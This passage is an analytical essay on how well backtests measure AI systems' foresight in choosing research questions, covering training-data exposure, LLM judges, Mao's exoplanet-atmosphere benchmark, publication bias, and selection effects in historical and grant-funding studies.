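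The main drawback of training a model only on old text is that there is much less of it. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing talkie* that TypewriterLM had 54 billion of them and talkie 260 billion. Llama 3.3 had about 15 trillion, nearly 60 times as many as talkie. The mix of sources matters too. The developer of *GPT-1964*, trained on text from 1900 to 1964, calls it "mostly useless" because its training data had so much newspaper text that it writes like a newspaper whatever the prompt. Training a small model can be cheap. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) puts the computing cost of a model with 774 million parameters at $1,440, but what the model wrote was less coherent than GPT-4o's writing.

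*Chronologic* (2026) uses questions about the past to measure how much ability a model loses when it is date-limited. The chat version of talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge, against 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 25.5 for a modern model about half talkie's size. When the test instead checked which of several answers a model rated most probable, talkie did best in every category, partly because modern models give higher probability to answers that sound modern. A backtest that uses lists could likewise score a date-limited model by the probability it gives each direction. If the model still chose badly, though, the tester couldn't tell whether foresight was impossible or the model was too weak to follow the science.

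### Does exposure make much difference?

There is some evidence that reading the outcome barely changes the scores, and if so, none of these defences would be worth the trouble. Wu and colleagues compared CUSP results from before and after the training cutoff for the four models that had questions on both sides.

| Model | Multiple choice: before | Multiple choice: after | Yes or no: before | Yes or no: after |
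|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 79.2% | 50.3% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.2% | 69.9% | 49.5% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61.9% | 58.9% | 48.8% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 49.7% | 46.6% | 47.6% | 52.6% |

The differences are small. Wu and colleagues conclude that whether a model could have read about a result doesn't fully explain how well it does. They also found that search helped on results from before the training cutoff, even when it returned only material from before that date. If the models had remembered those results well, search should have added little.

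However, the yes-or-no questions couldn't have revealed much, because GPT-5.4 did poorly on them even when it could look up the answers, and faintly remembering a paper helps less than reading it. The multiple-choice questions are more informative, since GPT-5.4 got close to full marks on them with web search. All four models scored 3 to 6 percentage points lower on the multiple-choice questions from after their cutoff. That looks like a modest effect of exposure, though the later questions may also have been a little harder.

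The models predicted publication dates more accurately for results from after their training cutoff than for results they might have read about. This is because they tended to guess too late, often 2026 or beyond, which put their guesses closer to the dates of later results.

*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason for caution. A language model wrote 1,643 questions, each needing at least five steps of reasoning, based on theorems in mathematics and physics papers. Eight models' scores didn't drop on questions from papers published after their training cutoffs, and were about two percentage points higher on average. This might mean that the models hadn't read the earlier papers, or that reading them made no difference.

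Zhang, Dev and colleagues then blanked out key terms in abstracts and asked models to fill them in. On 400 of the same papers, three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower for papers from after their cutoffs. Another three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on papers from an earlier benchmark, where other researchers had also found no drop with model-written questions. So the models remembered something of the papers, but this helped them only on the fill-in-the-blank questions. Having seen the abstract helps a model little when it has to work out a bound from a theorem, because it still has to do the mathematics. GPT-4o wrote CUSP's questions from abstracts in its own words, so if scores there differ little before and after a cutoff, the wording may be part of the reason.

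Li, Wan and colleagues found the same split between remembering and forecasting in finance. GPT-5.6 Sol recalled companies' quarterly earnings 87% of the time for results from before its measured cutoff and 31% of the time for later ones. When the researchers gave it only the financial data available before the quarter and asked for a forecast, its errors grew in the later period, but no more than those of an older model that had read about neither period. The test covered 50 companies, so it could have missed a small effect. In another task, ranking 30 American stocks and funds by expected return, four newer models performed worse relative to the older one after their cutoffs, but they showed no clear decline on the Chinese market.

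How much exposure matters therefore depends on what the task rewards. A model could easily retain a sense of which topics became popular, which helps on a test of question choice under any scoring method. It could also retain the vocabulary of later papers, which helps when the score comes from embeddings, as in HindSight. A small effect of exposure in CUSP is weak evidence about how much either would help.

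A tester could check directly for the effect of having read the outcome by running two versions of one model on the same backtest, such as the 2015 and 2020 versions of ChronoGPT with a cutoff at the end of 2015 and a window to 2020. The difference in their scores would include both that effect and any general improvement in the model. The tester could estimate the general improvement by running both versions on a window that starts after 2020. Some existing comparisons do part of this, including Mao's astronomy test at four cutoffs and Zhong and colleagues' tests of older and newer models.

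### Clean tests leave little time

A current model is least likely to have read about what happened after its release, but that period is still short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the test window starts then and runs for the four years that Mao recommends, the score will not be available until autumn 2030. FutureSearch says it can backtest current models over only the past few months, and that going back a year or more would require an earlier generation of models, which forecast much worse.

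A research question can hardly prove fruitful within a few months, though that may be long enough to see who wins an election. With so short a window, as in ForeSci, a model scores well mostly by noticing what is already under way. The five materials that Tshitoyan and colleagues' program ranked highest in 2009 would all have counted as failures after six months.

Comparing several models shortens the window further. Li, Wang and colleagues point out that a fair comparison needs questions from after the latest training cutoff in the group. When a tester adds a new model to an old leaderboard, the clean window for all the models restarts at the new model's cutoff. The older models can keep their own windows, but then the scores are no longer directly comparable.

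## Can a backtest tell foresight from knowing which topics are active?

A system can do well in a backtest without having read any later papers, by asking about topics that were active at the cutoff. Active topics tend to stay active for a few years, so later papers will touch on almost any sensible question about them. Mao's backtest, on the atmospheres of planets around other stars, is meant to separate knowledge of active topics from foresight and from memory of later papers. It compares several ways of producing questions, repeats the comparison at four cutoffs, and checks the judge against people and other models.

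### Separate labels for a question and its premise

For each question, an embedding search finds the eight closest abstracts from the outcome window. The language model GPT-4.1 then uses them to label the question as answered, partially addressed, posed by researchers but still open, or not addressed. Mao counts a question as engaged unless it is labeled "not addressed". A separate label records whether later work supported, weakened or refuted the question's premise, or left it plausible.

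The premise needs its own label because researchers sometimes answer a question by finding that the claim behind it was wrong. Mao's main example concerns water on HD 209458 b, a giant planet very close to its star. When the planet passes in front of the star, some starlight shines through its atmosphere, where each gas absorbs particular wavelengths. Astronomers estimate how much of each gas is there by adjusting a model atmosphere until it reproduces the light they measured. *HD 209458b in New Light* (2017) reported far less water than the planet would have with the Sun's mix of elements. Three versions of its model ruled out the solar amount at more than three standard deviations.

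Mao's system used papers published by the end of 2020. It generated the question of whether the low figure was real or came from the assumptions in the model atmosphere, along with a plan to compare independent methods on the same data and on new data. According to Mao, three later analyses did this and found that the amount of water was consistent with solar. Mao therefore labels the question answered and its premise refuted.

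Mao's descriptions of these analyses fit three papers from 2025, which agree less closely than the descriptions suggest. *Osiris revisited* (Bachmann, Kreidberg and colleagues, 2025) reprocessed the original data from the Hubble Space Telescope and added data from the newer James Webb Space Telescope (JWST). Its estimate, averaged over several assumptions about clouds, was 0.95 times the solar amount. *The watery atmosphere of HD 209458 b* (Finnerty, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) used a ground-based telescope and found that water makes up at least about 0.08% of the molecules, which is above the 0.05% that the 2017 paper took as solar.

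The third paper, *A Detailed Investigation of HD 209458 b HST & JWST Transmission Spectra* (2025), fits Mao's account less well. It found values consistent with solar when it assumed the gases were in chemical equilibrium. But its best-fitting model, which let the amount of each gas vary freely, still gave highly sub-solar values. "Refuted" is a reasonable label for the 2017 claim, though a careful reader could also have chosen "weakened".

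The meaning of "premise" also shifts between questions. The 2017 paper reported signs of ammonia or hydrogen cyanide too, and another of Mao's questions asked whether the Hubble data independently supported this. Later work set strict upper limits on both gases. Mao treats the doubt about the detection as the premise and labels it supported, because the doubt turned out to be justified. In the water question, Mao treated the published claim as the premise. By that standard, the ammonia premise would probably count as weakened or refuted as well.

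### Was the water question ahead of its time?

Mao considers a refuted premise the most valuable outcome, because the system has to pick out a published claim as fragile before researchers overturn it. In this case, researchers were already disputing the claim. Bachmann and colleagues list three studies from 2016 and 2018 that found water at solar levels or higher in the same Hubble data. After the cutoff but before the 2025 papers, *Methods for Incorporating Model Uncertainty into Exoplanet Atmospheric Analysis* (2023) found that estimates from Hubble data alone depended strongly on the choice of model.

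Astronomers had also already planned new observations of the planet. *JWST GTO Observation Specifications*, from STScI, which runs the telescope's science operations, describes observing programmes that astronomers submitted in February 2018. The programmes cover HD 209458 b and three other subjects of Mao's ten questions: HD 189733 b, WASP-121 b and planets of the star TRAPPIST-1. *JWST transmission spectroscopy of HD 209458b* (Xue, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reports observations made in November 2022 under one of these programmes. Anyone who had read the specifications in 2020 could have predicted more papers about the planet's water. The question was still a good one, but asking it mostly required knowing what astronomers were arguing about.

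The people who edited the questions also knew the later literature. The water question originally assumed the low figure, and Mao acknowledges that later work could refute its premise only because an editor had reworded the question. Another question asks whether JWST has confirmed pre-launch predictions about detecting carbon dioxide around TRAPPIST-1. JWST launched in December 2021, so nobody could have asked the question in that form at the cutoff. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao's companion paper about the system, says an editor reframed this question for the historical test.

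### Ten out of ten

The system that produced the ten questions depends heavily on human judgment. A language model extracts claims from abstracts, and a program pairs claims from different papers about the same planet and topic. The program found 161 pairs that might conflict. A reviewer checked the 16 highest-ranked pairs and found only one real contradiction, between wind speeds of about 8 and 1.7 kilometres per second on HD 189733 b. Most of the draft questions, including the one about water, came instead from conclusions that rested on a single set of data.

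Later papers answered two of the ten questions and partially addressed seven. The remaining question was still open, but other researchers had independently posed it. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* gives as its central quantitative result that none of the ten was ignored.

Mao then tested 424 questions from simpler sources, using the same cutoff but larger collections of papers. For the random questions, Mao used a template to ask whether the main result of a randomly drawn paper was robust, and used a similar template for the most-cited papers. Mao also collected open questions stated in reviews, and asked GPT-4.1 for the most valuable open questions after showing it 60 abstracts. The last row of the table shows the results for the original ten questions when GPT-4.1 judged them against the larger collection.

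| Source of questions | Number | Engaged | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random papers, template | 125 | 73% | 11% | 0% |
| Most-cited papers, template | 125 | 87% | 26% | 3% |
| Open questions from reviews | 49 | 92% | 22% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 asked directly | 125 | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Mao's original ten | 10 | 80% | 30% | 10% |

If each random question has a 73% chance of engagement, ten of them would all succeed about 4% of the time, so ten out of ten looks better than random selection. It looks less impressive next to GPT-4.1, which at a 96% success rate would score ten out of ten about two-thirds of the time (0.96¹⁰).

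The original score also came from a more generous procedure, in which people checked GPT-4.1's labels and strengthened two of them. Without those human changes, GPT-4.1 counted nine of the same ten questions as engaged, and eight with the larger collection. Ten random questions would include eight or more engaged ones about 46% of the time. When both are judged the same way, the engagement rate gives no reason to think that the system chose better than a random draw.

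Some of the original labels were lenient too. The label for a question about patchy clouds on HD 189733 b and HAT-P-11 b relied partly on a study of a different planet, HAT-P-18 b. Mao had also collected the later papers with searches aimed at the planets in the ten questions. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* acknowledges that these searches and the planets' popularity help explain why no question was ignored.

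The answered rate is more informative because random questions score further below the maximum on it. In the larger collection, later papers answered three of the original ten questions, and random questions would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Later papers answered 15% of GPT-4.1's questions, which was not clearly above the 11% for random questions (p = 0.42). The questions about highly cited papers did clearly better than random ones (p = 0.005), but Mao had picked those papers using current citation counts, which include citations from after the cutoff.

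The larger test also changed what the refuted water claim seemed to show. In the pilot, none of the ten questions from each simpler source had a refuted premise. With 125 questions, the template about highly cited papers produced four that did, and one of them was based on the same claim about water on HD 209458 b. That template only turns a famous result into a question about whether it is right, without detecting any conflict.

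The original system still has the higher rate of refuted premises, 10% against 3.2%, but the 10% comes from a single question (p = 0.32). Mao estimates that a fair comparison would need 209 questions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The actual comparison had about a 12% chance. Even 209 could be far too few, because the system's true rate is unknown. If it were 6%, each group would need roughly 900.

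The system can't easily supply that many, because its best questions depend on people reviewing claims by hand. Mao built both the system and the benchmark it leads, and the paper acknowledges this conflict of interest. The questions, labels and code are public, so other researchers can recheck the results or enter their own systems.

### The same conflict in two wordings

Mao next investigated where successful questions come from. A simple program that used no language model searched the earlier abstracts for pairs that disagreed about the same planet or other catalogued object, such as one that reported detecting a gas there and another that reported finding none. GPT-4.1 wrote a question from each conflict, and a fixed template produced a second question from the same conflict. Mao compared both sets with the questions that GPT-4.1 had written without a list of conflicts.

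| 125 questions from each | Engaged | Answered | Premise refuted | Names a specific object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 96% | 15% | 0% | 5% |
| Conflict worded by the model | 74% | 39% | 13% | 95% |
| Conflict in a fixed template | 77% | 25% | 2% | 100% |

The model alone had the highest engagement and the lowest answered rate, as one would expect from broad questions on active topics, which many papers touch on without settling. Engagement therefore mostly reflects knowledge of what a field is working on. Similarly, broad ideas got more matches in Li and colleagues' machine-learning test.

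Mao concludes that the foresight measured here comes mainly from the evidence available at the cutoff, and that the language model contributes by turning that evidence into a clear question. This argument depends on the template, which uses no model that could have been trained on text from after the cutoff. But the template's lead over the model alone, 25% against 15%, could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

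The worded conflicts produced 49 answered questions against 19 for the model alone, a gap too large to put down to chance. The gap between the worded and templated conflicts (39% against 25%) is harder to interpret. Both versions describe the same disagreement between the same two papers, and later researchers either settled that disagreement or didn't. The gap must therefore come from the wording, such as a detail that GPT-4.1 added or a phrase that brought up better papers in the search.

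Li and colleagues had suggested a similar experiment that would score two versions of one idea against the same papers. They would also have someone confirm that the two versions share the same core content. This experiment lacked that check, so we can't tell whether GPT-4.1 merely expressed each conflict more clearly or turned it into a better question.

Mao favours clarity as the explanation, because a sharp either-or question is easier to judge. GPT-4.1 may also have known how some of the conflicts ended and worded the questions accordingly. It was also the judge, so it may have found its own phrasing easier to match to an answer. A preference for its own style could explain part of the advantage over the template, but it can't explain all the results, since GPT-4.1 also wrote the broad questions that did poorly.

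The gap in answered questions between the two wordings is only suggestive (p = 0.02), because Mao ran roughly twenty tests and some would produce low p-values by luck. The correction for this divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 for twenty. The gap in refuted premises (p = 0.003) narrowly misses that threshold, although Mao says it survives the correction.

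Mao prompted GPT-4.1 in only one way, asking for valuable questions rather than narrow ones. A tester could also tell the model to name a planet and a decisive measurement, still without giving it any conflicts. This would help separate the value of the conflicts from the value of a sharp question. If the answered rate rose to about 39%, the list of conflicts would not be adding much.

### Four cutoffs

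If GPT-4.1 relied on memory, its questions should do worse when the outcome window comes after its training data. Mao therefore repeated the comparison with cutoffs in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024. GPT-4.1's training data ends in June 2024, and the last outcome window runs from 2025 to June 2026. Each figure below is the share of about 50 questions that later papers answered.

| Source of questions | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2024 |
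|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22% | 12% | 10% | 16% |
| Conflict worded by the model | 31% | 26% | 34% | 32% |
| Conflict in a fixed template | 10% | 6% | 16% | 4% |
| Random papers, template | 12% | 6% | 4% | 6% |

The answered rate for the model alone didn't decline. It was 16% at the 2024 cutoff, compared with an average of 14.7% at the earlier ones. At every cutoff, later papers engaged with 92% to 98% of the model's questions. Mao takes this as evidence that the model relies on a general sense of which topics are active, which doesn't require any memory of later papers.

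That interpretation is plausible, but the test could easily have missed an effect of memory. The 16% is eight questions out of 50, so the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. The last window is also less than half as long as the others.

Mao found two possible signs that the model relied on memory of later research. Its only two refuted premises came at the 2010 cutoff, and the research that followed that cutoff was the most likely to be in its training data. The average similarity between its wording and the closest later paper was also slightly higher inside its training period (0.717 to 0.724) than after it (0.703). Both differences are too small to show whether the model relied on memory.

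The results for the template are a bigger problem for Mao's conclusion. Over all four cutoffs, later papers answered 18 of the template's 198 questions (9%), compared with 30 of the model's 200 (15%) and 14 of the 200 random questions (7%). The template still did better than the model at the 2020 cutoff, which the larger experiment used, but it did worse at the other three. The evidence here that the model alone beats the template (p of about 0.1) is nearly as strong as the earlier evidence for the opposite.

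The template's two-point lead over random questions could easily be luck, but the model's eight-point lead would arise by chance less than once in fifty tries. Mao describes the model's answered rate as indistinguishable from that of random questions, which is true of the larger experiment but doesn't fit these pooled figures.

Mao's summary also claims that in every period, a generator without a language model found premises that later work refuted. In the four-cutoff results, though, the template had no refuted premises at any cutoff. The worded conflicts had some at all four (6, 3, 6 and 5), but a language model wrote those questions.

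These results support the narrower conclusion that detected conflicts and a model that words them do better together than either does alone. The combination kept its lead at the 2024 cutoff, with 32% of its questions answered and five premises refuted, so memory of papers from the outcome window can't explain that lead. A smaller doubt remains because the conflicts came from abstracts published between 2019 and 2024. Mao points out that GPT-4.1 may have read early-2024 papers that resolved some of them, which could have influenced its wording.

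### Giving credit for specific questions

Mao also devised a score that gives less credit to broad questions. A question earns one point for naming a particular object, one for making a measurable claim, and one for stating what would distinguish the possible answers. The score is the sum of these points divided by three, then multiplied by 1 if the question was answered, 0.5 if it was partially addressed, 0.25 if it was posed but open, and 0 if it was ignored.

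A question with all three points scores 0.5 if later papers partially address it, while a question with one point scores 0.33 even if they answer it completely. This is the reverse of their order under the answered rate, and it makes asking about everything at once less rewarding.

On this scale, the conflict-based questions averaged between 0.34 and 0.43, random questions between 0.24 and 0.26, and questions from the model alone between 0.18 and 0.23. The original ten averaged 0.40. Part of this ordering follows from how the questions were made. The search for conflicts starts from named objects, so its questions nearly always earn the point for naming one, and the templates contain a phrase about testing that earns another. The score is useful for catching vague questions, but much of the difference between these sources existed before anyone consulted a later paper.

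### Checking the judge

To test whether GPT-4.1 was only recognising shared topics, Mao took 90 questions and gave each one the papers found for a different question. GPT-4.1 judged 74% of the questions to be engaged when shown their own papers and 20% when shown the wrong ones, so it was doing more than recognising the field. A few of the 20% may not be errors, since a paper about one planet's clouds can bear on a broad question about clouds.

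The judge matched specific questions by mistake less often. When given the wrong papers, it counted one of 16 worded conflicts as engaged, compared with five of 16 questions about highly cited papers. Such mistakes therefore probably inflate engagement rates more for broad questions, adding to the advantage they already have.

When GPT-4.1 judged the same questions twice more with the same instructions, its fate labels matched the originals 97% and 93% of the time. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reduced kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, to 0.68. Kappa fell to 0.57 when Mao replaced the label names with neutral codes but kept the definitions, so GPT-4.1 was partly responding to the everyday meaning of words like "answered".

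Mao and a paid team of professional annotators then labelled the same 90 questions separately, without knowing which system had written each one. They agreed on each question's fate 41% to 44% of the time, and kappa was only 0.17 for both the fate and premise labels. Mao blames the definitions, which leave it unclear how much evidence makes a question "answered" and when a related paper counts as engagement.

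Mao's labels agreed poorly with everyone else's, and Mao marked far fewer questions as ignored than the professionals did. The pilot's final labels were also the author's, so its score of ten out of ten depends on a standard of engagement that the professionals might not have applied.

Five language models agreed with the professionals about as much as Mao did, with kappas from 0.17 to 0.26. GPT-4.1 had the highest kappa, ahead of two much newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Those two agreed with each other far more than with the professionals, with a kappa of 0.60. If Mao had tested the judge only against other language models, the judge would have seemed much more reliable than it did when compared with people.

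Mao therefore advises against quoting any rate without naming the judge, and relies on comparisons between systems scored by the same judge. To check four of these comparisons, Mao had two other OpenAI models judge 40 questions from each source.

| Comparison | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worded conflicts are answered more often than the model's own questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
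| The model's own questions are engaged more often than random ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worded conflicts have more refuted premises than the model's own questions | Yes | Yes | Tie at zero |
| Templated conflicts are answered more often than the model's own questions | Yes | Tie at zero | Tie at zero |

No judge reversed a comparison. But Mao's argument about evidence without a model depends on the bottom row, and only GPT-4.1's judgments support it. The other two judges almost never used the label "answered", so their ties don't count strongly against it. The table also leaves out the comparison between worded and templated conflicts, where a preference for the model's own wording would have the most effect.

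Using the same judge throughout doesn't remove that kind of bias, because a judge can favour one style of question every time. The human labels can't correct for it, since Mao balanced the 90 questions across sources and outcomes, which removed most of the differences in success rates. A better check would have people label random samples of worded and templated conflicts without knowing which was which. They would first need definitions they could apply consistently.

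### Questions for 2027 to 2030

For the prospective test, Mao published digital fingerprints of the 200 questions frozen on 17 August 2026, so that anyone can detect later changes. Fifty came from each of four sources: the model alone, conflicts worded by the model, conflicts in a template, and random papers. The questions draw on 9,133 papers published from 2015 up to that day. The outcome window runs from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030. It opens four and a half months after the freeze, which should exclude some papers that were already nearly finished.

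This test rules out memory of the outcome, but not the advantage of knowing which topics were active in August 2026 or the effect of wording on the judge. Mao plans to use the same scoring procedure, and to report a second set of results if more reliable labels exist by then.

Fifty questions per source should be enough to show whether worded conflicts beat templated ones by as much as they did across the four cutoffs (31% to 9%), but too few to settle the disputed comparison between the template and the model alone. Even if the true answered rates were 25% and 15%, as in the larger experiment, Mao would need about 250 questions from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The set includes no questions from the system that produced the original ten, so the test won't show whether that system finds mistaken claims more often than a template about famous papers does.

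## What is lost when the record holds only work that survived?

Most backtests count a question as a failure if no later paper took it up. A team may have spent two years on that question, found nothing and never published, but it gets the same zero as a question nobody wanted to pursue. This lowers scores. It can also change which system looks better, because work on some kinds of question goes unpublished far more often than work on others.

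### Six filters

A question must pass through six filters to enter the record. Somebody has to think of it, somebody has to pay for it, and a team has to do the work and write it up. A journal or conference then has to publish the paper, and a database has to index it.

The first filter removes questions that nobody wrote down. A tester who collects open questions from review articles can offer a system only the questions the reviewers chose to mention. A system that writes its own questions isn't limited to these, but a question can't be matched, however good it is, if nobody else thinks of it during the outcome window.

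Funding decisions remove most of what is left, at least in fields where research is expensive. In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, Lindner and Nakamura (2015) looked at 39,337 new applications in 2007 and 2008 for the standard research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded 17.4% of them.

This filter seems to be harder on unusual questions. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues had 142 faculty members at a medical research university evaluate 150 grant proposals. An increase of one standard deviation in a proposal's novelty lowered its expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. This penalty is small, but it matters near the funding line. At the NIH, where lower percentiles are better, 86% of applications between the 10th and 15th percentiles were funded, compared with 57% of those between the 15th and 20th. Averaging reviewers' scores may add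 to the problem. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that agencies typically go by the average score, and that novel ideas are less likely to get high ratings from every reviewer.

Researchers drop some questions when the patients, the instrument or the postdoc never arrive, and the work also changes the questions they keep. Lindner and Nakamura found that NIH institutes awarded smaller budgets and shorter projects than applicants had asked for. They also describe how institutes negotiate changes in response to reviewers' criticisms. A grant may therefore lead to several papers, none of which answers the question in the application.

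The tester is partly responsible for the last filter. For example, the collection used by Tshitoyan and colleagues lacked earlier papers on many of the materials they treated as untested.

### How the risky questions come to look better

Suppose researchers pursue 100 safe questions and 100 risky ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Safe | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Questions chosen | 100 | 100 |
| Published | 60 | 20 |
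| Influential | 6 | 4 |
| Influential, as a share of published papers | 10% | 20% |
| Influential, as a share of questions chosen | 6% | 4% |

Among the published papers, risky work is twice as likely to be influential. But the bottom row, where safe questions do better, is more relevant to someone deciding what to work on next.

We can't tell from the papers alone which strategy is better per question, because that depends on how many risky questions never led to a published paper. If 20% of published risky papers become influential, the risky strategy beats the safer strategy's 6 influential papers per 100 questions whenever more than 30 of its own 100 questions reach publication, since 20% of 30 is 6. A reader of the journals can't tell whether 20 or 40 of them did.

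Leaving out failed projects also hides the work spent on them. If a failed project takes a third as much work as a published one, the 100 risky questions take as much work as 47 published projects, and the 100 safe ones as much as 73. For the work of 100 published projects, the risky questions produce 8.6 influential papers and the safe ones 8.2, so the two strategies are about equal.

A backtest here can favor either risky or safe questions too much. If the tester draws the candidates from published papers and asks which became influential, a system that always picks risky questions scores 20% and one that always picks safe questions scores 10%. If she draws them from everything researchers set out to do and counts any later paper as a success, the safe system wins by 60% to 20%. A funder would want to know the share of all attempted questions that led to influential papers, which is 6%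 for the safe system and 4% for the risky one, and neither test measures that.

### What became of 221 approved studies

Researchers can rarely count the studies that disappeared, but Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) did so in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, using the archive of TESS (Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences). TESS is an American programme that runs experiments inside surveys, for example by changing the wording of a question for some respondents. Researchers propose experiments, TESS accepts fewer than a quarter of them, and a survey firm runs nearly all of the accepted ones on representative samples of American adults. The archive holds the experiments that were run, so every study in it had already passed the first three filters.

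Franco and colleagues started with 249 studies from 2002 to 2012. They searched for the resulting papers and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies they couldn't trace. They excluded seven studies that had appeared as book chapters and 21 with missing information, which left 221. They called a result strong if it supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, and null if it supported few or none.

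| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written up but unpublished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 | 31 | 56 |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 | 32 | 40 |
| Null | 48 | 31 | 7 | 10 |

Authors published 62% of the studies with strong results and 21% of those with null results. Null results made up 22% of the studies but only 9% of the publications.

Most of the loss happened before any editor saw a paper. Authors never wrote up 65% of the null results, compared with 4% of the strong ones. Once written, null and strong papers were published at similar rates, 59% (10 of 17) and 64% (56 of 87). But 17 papers are too few to rule out a moderate bias among editors, and authors may have written up only the null results they expected to get published.

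Franco and colleagues also read 26 detailed emails from authors who had left a null result unwritten. Fifteen authors thought a null result couldn't be published, even if they found it interesting, and nine had prioritized other projects. The remaining two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. A backtest would count those two questions as successes because the better studies, which found no support, were never written up.

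A null result is still an answer, and TESS required samples large enough to detect the expected effects. Suppose half of one system's questions and a fifth of another's come out null, and the rest of their results are strong. At the rates in the table, 41% of the first system's questions would be published and 53% of the second's. The second system would score higher because more of its hypotheses turned out to be true, even if its questions were no more worth asking.

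Nearly half of the 249 studies came from political scientists, so the exact rates may not carry over to other fields. Franco and colleagues also relied on researchers' own descriptions of their results, and a few of the most recent studies may have come out after the January 2014 count. They argue that the bias is unlikely to be milder elsewhere in social science, because people who have worked to win a TESS grant have more reason than most to publish whatever they find. That seems right for surveys, but a chemist whose reaction doesn't work may not even have a null result to report.

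### Starting from the successes

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense tried to find out which kinds of research had proved useful. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams searched 20 military systems, including the Polaris missile and a transport aircraft, for science and technology that each system's predecessor had lacked. (The study is unrelated to Jiang's benchmark of the same name.) The teams traced each advance to one or more "events", meaning a new idea and the first work to test it. They found 710 events and classed 91% as research in technology.

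Chalmers Sherwin, who led the project with Raymond Isenson, reported in a summary that a recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95% of the events. Only 0.3% came from undirected science, research that nobody commissioned to solve a particular problem.

It is tempting to conclude that research succeeds more often when it starts from a need. But the 95% describes where the successes came from, and we want to know how often each kind of research succeeds. The two are related as follows:

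P(success | need) = P(need | success) × P(success) / P(need)

The teams measured only P(need | success), the share of successes that began with a need. The other two terms require a count of all projects, including the failures. Suppose 950 of 1,000 successes began with a need and 50 began with curiosity. If researchers had started 9,500 projects from need and 500 from curiosity, both kinds would have succeeded 10% of the time. If they had started 19,000 from need and 500 from curiosity, the same 1,000 successes would mean a success rate of 5% for need and 10% for curiosity.

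The final report admits that because the teams studied only successes, the best way of managing research in its sample can't guarantee success. It then assumes that other ways must have failed at least slightly more often, because fewer successes came from them. That doesn't follow unless we know how often anyone tried them.

The project had a rough denominator for one comparison, which was the applied research funds that universities, industry and military laboratories each received. Each group's share of the events matched its share of the funds to within a few percentage points. Universities produced only about 6% or 7% of the new technology, but they also received a small share of the funds. The report concludes that none of the three was significantly more efficient than the others.

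Even when a study compares successes with all the work done, the result depends heavily on what counts as a success. By the report's estimates, industry and other federal agencies accounted for more than a third of the spending on science and technology but supplied only about 5% of the knowledge used in the weapons. Most of their work was presumably never meant for weapons, and the teams had no way to credit it for improving medicine or telephones.

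The project also looked back only to 1945, while some undirected research took 20 years or more to reach a weapon. According to Sherwin's summary, the results don't call into question the value of such research over 50 years or more. The percentages give every event the same weight, even though one of the few events from basic science was the transistor (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019).

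Another study of the time, TRACES, looked at recent civilian technologies, including birth control pills and video recorders. Readers have often taken it as a defense of basic science against Hindsight. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine argues that TRACES can't refute Hindsight because the two studied different things. A wholly new product such as the video recorder probably lies closer to basic science than the next version of a missile does. The conclusion then depends heavily on which successes the researchers start from. TRACES also didn't count the basic research that led nowhere.

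The method has stayed in use. *Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (Chait, Lyons and colleagues, 2007) draws on studies called Project Hindsight Revisited, which traced the development of four weapons in service with the US Army, including the Abrams tank and the Apache helicopter. Such histories are useful for describing how a successful project unfolded, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate because the sample excludes weapons the Army cancelled.

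A backtest can avoid this problem by starting from choices and following them forward. Some recent benchmarks lack this advantage. Wu and colleagues built theirs from published results, and Wang and colleagues took their research questions from later papers, so in both cases someone had already pursued the question and published an answer.

### Funded grants and a narrow range

A grant archive records projects near their start, including those that produced nothing. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reports that 334 of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, or 17%, received no citations. A database of papers would have no entry for a grant that led to no paper.

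Public archives leave out the applications that funders rejected, and this can make good judgment look bad. Suppose reviewers rank ten proposals and all ten go ahead. In the reviewers' order, the proposals turn out 3rd, 1st, 2nd, 5th, 4th, 7th, 6th, 9th, 10th and 8th best. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.90. Now suppose the agency had funded only the reviewers' top three. Those proposals would finish 3rd, 1st and 2nd, which is a correlation of −0.5. Someone with only these results might conclude that the reviewers did worse than chance, even though they had picked the three best proposals.

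Statisticians call this restriction of range. If r is the correlation among all applications, and u is the spread of scores among the funded ones divided by the spread among all of them, the correlation among funded applications will be about

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This assumes that outcomes rise steadily with scores and vary equally at every score. If scores follow a bell curve and an agency funds the top 17.4%, as the NIH did, u is about 0.45. A correlation of 0.5 then shrinks to 0.25, and the scores account for 6% of the variation in outcomes instead of 25%.

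Lindner and Nakamura give a real example from the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who developed a test to select trainee pilots. Test scores correlated 0.64 with completing the training among all applicants, but only 0.18 among the top-scoring 13%. The formula predicts about 0.34 for that group, so something else, perhaps chance, probably added to the drop.

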